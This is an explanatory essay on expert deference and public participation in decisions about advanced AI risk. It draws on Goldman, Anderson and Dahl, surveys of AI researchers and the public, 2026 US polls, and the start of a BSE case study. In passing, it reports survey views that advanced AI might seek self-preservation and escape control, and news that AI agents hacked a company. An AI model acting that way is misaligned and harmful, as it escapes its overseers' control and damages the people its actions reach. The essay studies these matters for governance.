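# Expert Deference and Public Participation in Decisions About Advanced AI Risk

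## Expert deference and public participation: the basic ideas

Advanced AI risk is the chance of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, either because people misuse them or because humans lose control of them. Companies, government officials and the experts they consult make most of the decisions about how much of this risk to accept. Other people share the consequences, and mostly have to take the experts' word for how large the risk is. Expert deference means that people who cannot judge the evidence themselves rely on people who can, or who seem able to. Public participation is any arrangement that lets people other than the decision-makers influence the decisions.

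*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. More than 100 AI experts contributed to the review, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the review's three categories of risk: malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. Loss of control means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and that regaining control is expensive or impossible. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* notes that some experts call this implausible, while others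 think it likely enough to worry about. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* records substantial uncertainty about how much the biological knowledge in a model, which may be extensive, adds to the real danger of biological weapons, given the practical barriers to making them.

Deference is accepting a claim because of who makes it, without judging the evidence oneself. Most deference is harmless, and nobody could live without it. Airline passengers, for example, rely on others to inspect the engines. A reassurance is a statement that a risk is small or under control, made by someone whom others treat as an authority. Scrutiny is the examination of a claim or decision by people who did not make it and can challenge it. Crowding out happens when a reassurance leads others to stop asking questions, testing or preparing. Both true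 and false reassurances can crowd out scrutiny. The loss does little harm when the reassurance is true, but people who have stopped looking will have trouble finding out whether it is.

### Questions of fact and questions of acceptable risk

How likely a particular model is to help someone make a pathogen is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. How likely the harm must be before the developer should withhold the model is a question of value, and so is the question of who may profit from the risk while others bear the loss. Two people can agree that a release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about the release, without either being mistaken about computer science. One may be thinking of the medicines the model could help discover, and the other of the danger to her children from a product in which she has no stake.

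Professional risk management already separates deciding how much risk is acceptable from estimating the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An organisation first sets its objectives and its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, compares the estimates with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it meets them. Technical expertise contributes most to the estimates. The criteria are set earlier and can't be derived from test results.

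AI developers have often left those criteria vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had committed to bringing risks to an "acceptable" or "appropriate" level but never said what that level was. The assessors acknowledge that the science of AI risk assessment is immature, but they reasonably argue that any company releasing models accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down. They want developers to set a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

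The political scientist Robert Dahl made the general argument about nuclear weapons in a lecture in Chile. In *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) imagines a choice between two strategies. The first has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes it kills virtually everyone in the United States. The second makes war considerably more likely, but the war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Dahl thinks this choice has no expert answer and could not have one. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the probabilities, on how good or bad one considers the outcomes, and on one's attitude to risk, such as whether one would rather pursue the best result or avoid the worst. Training in physics or strategy is relevant to estimating the probabilities, but Dahl saw no reason to think that it improved moral judgement and suspected that it might blunt it.

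He also had experimental evidence from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people preferred the first. When the experimenters reworded the descriptions but kept them logically equivalent, most people preferred the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

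The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which these are, but argues that this does not give those people authority over the rest. As he puts it in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The inference needs a further premise linking expertise to authority, and Estlund thinks the obvious candidates fail because reasonable citizens could doubt them. *Estlund on Epistocracy* criticizes this objection for leaving some arguments for epistocracy, or rule by those who know, untouched. It also makes a separate, more modest case that greater expertise does not necessarily warrant greater authority. That modest view is enough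 for AI. A legislature may, and often should, hand a decision to a panel of scientists, but the panel's authority then comes from the legislature, which can take it back.

Facts and values cannot be separated neatly. Dahl himself stresses how closely they are connected. For example, whether it is ever permissible to be the first to use a nuclear weapon depends partly on how likely a small nuclear exchange is to become a total one. Values also enter the science. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that value judgements can play a legitimate part in building and assessing scientific theories. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson 2011) adds that scientists have no special expertise on those judgements and that ordinary people may criticise them. A tester who demands strong evidence before calling a model dangerous, but accepts weak evidence before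 calling it safe, has made a choice about who will bear the harm from mistakes, and that choice is part of what looks like a technical finding. The overlap between facts and values therefore gives experts no extra authority and, if anything, enlarges the part of their work that outsiders have standing to question.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The public still needs some estimate of the facts, and on AI the experts contradict one another. The standard treatment of this problem is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which considers a novice who must choose between two rival experts and cannot become an expert first. Goldman thinks John Hardwig went too far in earlier calling a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. The novice lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion, but may have her own reasons to think that one expert's grounds are better than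 the other's. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the rivals exchange, the number of other experts who agree with each, third-party appraisals of the rivals (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because much of what experts tell each other is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot check whether it is true. She can still notice whether one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, which is some sign that the first knows more. But this sign is unreliable, because quick, smooth answers may come from practice at debating rather than mastery of the subject. The AI debate takes place largely in interviews and on podcasts, where such practice is an advantage.

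Experts' interests are easier to see. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The same suspicion arises in AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, observe that officials rely on the academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it, and that these experts often work for the major suppliers or have ties to them. This makes Goldman's rule of trusting the unbiased expert over the biased one harder to apply, because it requires an unbiased expert who also knows the systems, though it doesn't show that the experts with ties are wrong. Goldman also worries about biases that run through a whole field, for example when researchers exaggerate their evidence to attract funds. That suspicion applies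 to people who study AI dangers for a living as well as to people who sell AI.

Goldman thinks track records are perhaps the best source of evidence for a novice deciding which experts to trust. Almost nobody in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right must have relevant knowledge, and a novice can recognise this without understanding how the forecaster makes them.

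This works badly for AI catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The first estimate implies about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second about 99%. If ten years pass without one, the novice has learned almost nothing about which expert to believe, even though their estimates differ tenfold. Experts do build up records on nearer questions, such as what models will be able to do next year. Those records deserve some weight, but skill at predicting a model's capabilities does not necessarily carry over to predicting how people, or the model itself, will use them.

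Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and casts doubt on whether novices who assess rival experts will reliably end up with a better justified belief than they started with.

Anderson asks whether an ordinary citizen with a high-school education and a web browser can tell if trustworthy experts have reached a consensus. She proposes checking individual experts for expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility, meaning a willingness to answer to other inquirers. To judge expertise, the citizen uses a ranking of eight levels, which runs from laypeople through scientists in other fields and active researchers to leaders of the relevant field. To judge honesty, the citizen looks for conflicts of interest, past misconduct and misleading use of evidence. Experts fail the test of epistemic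 responsibility if they withhold data or methods for no good reason, take claims to the press before putting them to fellow experts, or repeat a publicly refuted claim without acknowledging the refutation. The citizen then looks for a consensus in literature reviews, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. The citizen should accept a consensus despite a few dissenters, but it is best to suspend judgement if there is none yet.

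Anderson tests her method on climate change, where it works well. She cites a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% dealt with other matters, and none rejected it.

AI risk claims are harder to assess at nearly every step. People on the top rungs of the ladder of expertise disagree about the main question. It is also unclear which field's ladder to use, since a prize for work on neural networks is weak evidence of insight into how easily a terrorist group could grow a pathogen. Commercial and security secrecy makes responsibility harder to check. A developer may announce that its internal tests found little danger but not release the tests. Anderson's criterion concerns failing to share data "for no good reason", and a developer can have a good reason, since detailed results on weapons might help an attacker. A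 citizen cannot tell from outside whether the developer is being cautious or hiding embarrassing results. An independent review body, meaning an organisation outside the developer that examines its systems or risk claims and reports on them, might be able to.

Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable consensus on frontier AI, which they attribute to the speed of technical change. Anderson's advice in such cases is to suspend judgement. A citizen can do that, but a company with a finished model must either release it or hold it back, and a government that waits for agreement leaves that choice to the company. Somebody has to decide how to act while the experts disagree, which is again a question of value.

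### What a reassurance is worth

Goldman's treatment of numbers, the second of his sources, contains some simple mathematics that shows when a reassurance ought to reassure. Take invented figures. Before anyone has spoken, the chance that a system is dangerous is 10%. An expert who examines it says "safe" with probability 0.9 if it is safe, and with probability 0.3 if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the chance of danger once the expert has said "safe" is

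(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.03 ÷ 0.84, or about 3.6%.

The pattern is easier to follow in odds. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. The expert is three times as likely to call a safe system "safe" as to call a dangerous one "safe", so each independent "safe" statement divides the odds of danger by three.

| What the novice hears | Odds of danger | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
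| One expert says "safe" | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |
| Three independent experts say "safe" | 1 to 243 | 0.4% |
| One expert says "safe" and two repeat it | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |
| A speaker who would say "safe" in any case says it | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One expert says "not safe" | 7 to 9 | 44% |

The two who repeat the first expert add nothing, as Goldman proves. Let X be the first expert's statement and Y the second's. The weight of both together is the weight of X multiplied by the probability of Y given X if the system is safe, divided by the probability of Y given X if it is dangerous. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so Y leaves the weight unchanged. The same is true of someone who echoes the first expert only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same whether or not the system is safe. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

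A second expert's agreement adds weight only if she is less likely to agree when the first expert is wrong than when the first is right. If she is only slightly independent of the first, her agreement adds little. For example, a second expert who has read the first one's findings might agree with probability 0.95 when the system is safe and 0.8 when it is dangerous. Her agreement would then lower the chance of danger from 3.6% to 3.0%.

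The philosopher David Coady disputes the principle behind this in *When experts disagree*, arguing that it is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might count for something if the follower chose the expert carefully, since that choice is a kind of judgement on the expert. But such a follower is discriminating, and would have been less likely to follow someone who was wrong, so the arithmetic still holds. The objection does give us reason not to assume that anyone who repeats a view has merely copied it.

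The last two rows of the table are relevant to conflicts of interest. If a company's spokesman would call the product safe whatever the tests found, his statement leaves the probability of danger at 10%, even if he is sincere. A warning from the expert in the example changes the odds much more than a reassurance does, because she rarely raises a false alarm. A warning from an employee whose career depends on the product may deserve even more weight for the same reason.

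We can describe crowding out in the same terms. Suppose three agencies each planned to test the system, but after the first announces its result, the other two cancel their tests and endorse its finding. The public hears three reassurances and may well think the danger is 0.4%, but with only one test done it is 3.6%, nearly nine times as high. Nobody has lied, and the two agencies may each have thought it sensible to save the money.

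### Levels of participation and the five tests

If judgements about acceptable risk do not belong to experts alone, other people need a way to take part in them. The usual scale for describing how far they do is the Spectrum of Public Participation, from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michealson and Doug Sarno developed it in 1998, according to IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Spectrum Evolution*.

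The spectrum has five levels, and IAP2 (2018) attaches a promise to each. At the lowest level, *inform*, the authority gives people balanced information and promises to keep them informed. At *consult*, it asks for their views on an analysis or a set of options, and promises to listen and to tell them how their input influenced the decision. At *involve*, it works with them throughout and promises that the options will reflect their concerns. At *collaborate*, the public is a partner in each part of the decision, including the choice of the preferred solution, and the authority promises to adopt the public's recommendations as far as possible. At *empower*, the public decides, and the promise is "We will implement what you decide."

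A public consultation, in which an authority invites written comments or evidence from anyone, belongs at the consult level if the authority reports back. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members are chosen by lottery, a method called sortition, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. The level at which an assembly belongs depends on what the authority has promised to do with the recommendations, and it might be anything from an elaborate form of consultation to something close to a legislature.

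IAP2 is revising the scale. IAP2 (2026) put proposals to practitioners in a survey that closed in June, and a working group submitted its final recommendations in late July. These would no longer count "inform" as a level of participation, because one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a practitioner who took part in the discussions, describes the change as still awaiting IAP2's approval. Under the recommendations, many AI companies' published safety reports would not count as participation, however detailed they are.

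Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* points out that the spectrum describes participation only at its most constructive and leaves out what happens when an authority breaks its promise. An agency can announce that it is consulting the public, collect a thousand comments and read none of them. The level an agency claims is a poor guide to how much influence people have. Five plainer tests are better guides, and they apply equally to Britain's mad cow crisis, the evaluators who now work inside AI companies and the assembly proposals of 2026.

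1. Who sets the question? A government that asks how companies should label AI products has already settled that companies may sell them.
2. What can participants see? They might have the test results and the dissenting opinions, or only a summary by the company that made the system.
3. Do they get a hearing before the decision? Comments that arrive after a release date is fixed can affect the next model at best.
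4. Must the decider answer them? This is Anderson's check on responsibility, turned into a rule for institutions: someone with power has to respond to the objection, with reasons, and cannot simply repeat the original claim.
5. Can they change or stop the decision? A vote, a veto or a right to go to court would count, and so might a recommendation that a legislature has bound itself to follow.

The answers can differ from one test to another. An outside evaluator may see everything inside a company but have no power to delay a release, while voters in a referendum can stop a project they know very little about. The tests measure influence and the conditions for using it, but influence does not guarantee a wise choice. People with a veto and bad information may block something harmless or allow something dangerous, and so may experts with good information and a stake in the outcome.

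## What AI researchers and the public think, and what expert messages change

AI researchers are more optimistic about AI than the public is, though the two groups worry about many of the same harms. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, analyses answers from 4,260 researchers and is probably the largest survey of the field. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 5.3% finished it. More than three-quarters of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations, so the results reveal little about staff at the companies that build frontier models.

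Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the UK public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Among the public, 36% did not believe AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. A worldwide sample of researchers is a poor match for one country's public, but O'Donovan and colleagues checked the UK researchers in their sample separately and found no substantial differences.

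The 87% includes anyone who thinks AI's risks and benefits are equally enormous, so it should not be read as a judgement that AI is safe. Many researchers seem to think both are large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

AI researchers and the UK public agreed more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

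### A main worry is not a probability

The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of replies concerned existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. They present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's interest in long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on the harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

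That advice doesn't follow from the result, because the question measures which harm comes to mind first. That depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it will arrive and whether the respondent has already seen it happen. A researcher who thinks AI is certain to fill elections with fake videos and has a 5% chance of killing everyone might well name the fake videos.

A 2023 survey did ask for probabilities. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. These results are compatible with the 2024 survey, in which few researchers named that outcome as their main worry, because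 the typical researcher in 2023 thought it unlikely but far from negligible. If the 5% referred to extinction alone, it would amount to about 400 million expected deaths at today's population, which is a good reason for a government to take an interest even if hardly anyone ranks the risk first.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Both points are fair. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so the survey's median estimate is still a guess. But anyone setting a limit on acceptable risk needs at least a rough estimate of likelihood to compare it with, and a ranking of worries doesn't provide one.

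The ranking also depends on how the coders divided the replies. Besides existential risk, the list has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about unsafe AI (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together the five come to 12%, or slightly less if some replies fell into more than one category, which would be more than malicious use. One could equally combine the categories for bad or careless use, which O'Donovan and colleagues put at nearly 25%. Some of those replies may also concern very large harms, such as a terrorist using a model to make a pathogen.

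Both surveys are now old. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems have since become able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. This matters because researchers' worries were related to their expectations. In 2024, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 24% disagreed. The term has no settled definition, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not. If the progress of 2025 and 2026 has convinced more researchers that AGI is inevitable, the 3% has probably risen, though these figures can't show by how much.

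### Experts and the public

O'Donovan and colleagues also examined how researchers view public engagement. Similar shares of researchers in universities, firms and the public sector agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Researchers in firms were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much. In the open question, 5.4% named non-experts' misunderstanding of AI as their main worry, while 0.1%, a handful of people, named the lack of public involvement in governing it.

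Researchers who see the public this way are likely to think of engagement as teaching. The assumption that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it is called the deficit model, and O'Donovan and colleagues consider it mistaken. They were more encouraged that two-thirds of researchers thought the makers of AI systems should be accountable for their systems' effects. But a researcher can accept blame for harm and still not want anyone else to share in the decisions that led to it.

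The Pew Research Center surveyed members of the US public and 1,013 American AI experts in the summer and autumn of 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts.

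The answers about personal effects help explain the gap. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Another 43% of the public expected harm, and a third were unsure. More than half of the public was very or extremely worried about AI eliminating jobs, compared with a quarter of the experts. People who expect to gain from a technology have reason to accept more risk from it than people who expect to lose their jobs, and better information would not remove that part of the disagreement.

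The views of experts and the public were closer on regulation. Both groups were more often concerned that the government would do too little than too much, and majorities of both had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively or in companies to develop it responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. The private-sector experts may know more about how companies behave, or they may be giving their employers the benefit of the doubt; Pew's figures are consistent with either explanation.

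### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looks for the beliefs behind these differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control.

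Experts in the first cluster knew less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents had fair or good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew the literature on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

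This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through the fellowship that funded the study. They knew the concepts and were far more worried than the rest, and a group of that size can noticeably affect a correlation among 111 people.

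Field's results also show how much the apparent views of experts depend on a survey's wording. Before reading anything, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, but a journalist could cite the first to report that experts are alarmed, or the second to report that many are not.

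### What expert messages change

Field also ran a small experiment in which each expert read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, namely an account of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay about dangerous technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario of the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as evidence that experts have robust worldviews. It is at least as likely that the experiment was too small to detect a change, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text.

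A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 produced clearer changes. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes before taking questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event on the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both polls.

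The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. That sounds like a large shift, but respondents chose between seven broad ranges and the median moved up by a single range. The mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer twice. Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
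| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Kestin and Soares regard the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a misleading talk by a good speaker would also have changed people's estimates and made them more confident. A newcomer who has spent an hour with one side's leading advocate has heard only one expert, and Goldman's work on choosing between rival experts gives her little reason to be much more confident than before.

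The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 57% of the respondents put the risk at 40% or more before it began. There was no comparison group that heard a different speaker or no speaker at all. People who have just listened to a warning may feel they ought to report more worry, even anonymously, and nobody knows how many still held their new views a month later. Soares gave the talk and was also an author of the study. The fall among the experts is based on two people. However, before the event, the people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who didn't, which counts against Field's explanation of scepticism. The same may not be true elsewhere, because these people had all chosen to come.

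Influence on officials matters more for policy. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events that year, but the change suggests that officials also respond to events, whether or not an expert interprets them.

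The best test of expert messages to officials is a field experiment from late 2021, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, assigning each at random to one of six messages. Some messages offered expert information with a fact sheet, others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and the control message described the think tank. Some messages emphasised economic and geopolitical issues, and others social and ethical ones. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the material and who signed up for or attended a webinar on AI.

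Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. Economic and ethical messages worked equally well. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources and in states with less experience of AI policy. In a later article, Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as at least as persuasive as the expert information.

A click shows that somebody was interested enough to look, but not that a legislator changed her mind or her vote, so "persuasive" is too strong a word for these outcomes. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the emails went to legislative offices, so an assistant may have clicked. The percentages are also relative. If 10% of offices had responded to the control message, a 28% increase would bring the figure to 12.8%. The study's great strength is that it randomly assigned nearly all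 the legislators whose behaviour was in question, instead of volunteers at a lecture. It gives good evidence that expertise attracts legislators' attention and that a story attracts about as much.

None of these experiments tested a reassuring message. Field's expert texts were all warnings, Soares warned his audience, and the legislators received neutral facts or stories meant to interest them in AI policy. The results therefore don't show whether an expert who calls a model safe makes other people stop checking it.

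A direct test would give participants a description of a new model and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would read only the description. The second would also read an outside scientist's statement that the risk is small, the third would read the same statement from an employee of the developer, and the fourth would read a warning. Everyone could then open the model's test results, send in questions or spend part of a fixed budget on a second test of the model. The results would support the reassurance for half of each group and contain a plain flaw for the other half, for example that the testers never tried the dangerous task.

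The main outcome should be what people do rather than how worried they are, because a true reassurance ought to make them less worried. Crowding out would show up as fewer people opening the results, paying for a second test or finding the flaw. Suppose 30% of the first group opened the results and the scientist's statement cut this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 5,000 in all. The experiment would be worth running on legislative staff as well as the general public, since staff are closer to the decisions.

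### American polls in autumn 2026

By September 2026, AI had become an issue in the American midterm elections. As background, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow the development of the most advanced models.

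The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and published the results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports more of that poll's results. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll published on 21 October, and Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll.

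| Poll | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four positions on pace is closest to yours? | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated: 30%. Slow down: 47% |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27% and 8% |
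| *Wall Street Journal*, in Austin | Immediate federal regulation | In favour 57% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, in Austin | A pause in AI development and data centre construction, to put safeguards in place | In favour 63% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in ABC News | Is the growth of AI a high risk for human extinction? | High risk 33% |

Support for a halt ranges from 30% to 63% in this table. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, which more people chose than a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month that also found Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The *Wall Street Journal*'s pause question also covered data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons, so some of the 63% may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 72% would oppose a data centre in their own community, and Claims Journal links the backlash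 to rising electricity prices. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres softened when companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental damage.

Poll results on extinction vary as much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while in the ABC poll, 33% called extinction a high risk. Both figures may be right, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks unlikely. On China, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead was important, but in the same week slightly under half of AP-NORC's called competing with China extremely or very important. The polls' margins of error, 3.5 and 2.9 points, account for sampling error, but changing the question can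 change the result by 20 or 30 points.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for an organisation launched by the AI safety campaigner Alex Bores. Voters of both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. The first question was close to a leading one, and the ranking is more informative because it is not the result the sponsor would have hoped for. A politician could reasonably conclude that most voters want tighter control of AI but few would change their vote over it.

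Some conclusions about public opinion do not depend on how poll questions are worded. Most Americans think that AI is moving too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in AP-NORC's poll, and very few want it to go faster. An official who claimed public support for unrestricted development would be wrong. Trust is also low. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in AP-NORC's, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. A company's assurance that its model is safe will therefore probably not satisfy the public, even if it satisfies an official.

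The official cannot learn from a poll how dangerous a model is, what "independent" should mean in a safety standard, or how strict the standard should be. A poll also doesn't show what people would think after a weekend of studying the evidence and arguing about it. Polls do badly on the five tests of influence too, because the pollster sets the question, the respondents see no test results, and nobody in power has to reply to them or do what they want. On 29 September, two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews and one day before it published the results, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to police their own industry. The executives promised outside safety assessments, but only voluntary ones. Quinnipiac's respondents had favoured requiring such assessments by 86% to 9%, but nobody had to explain to the respondents why there would be no requirement.

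## Britain's mad cow crisis: official reassurance that failed

The crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) produced extensive records that bear on whether reassurance from experts makes other people stop checking. BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. Pathologists at a government laboratory identified it in November 1986, and for most of the next decade British ministers told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human illness, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is also fatal, and many of its first victims were in their teens and twenties. It had killed 86 people by February 2001, according to the agriculture minister's figures in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. The British total is now 178.

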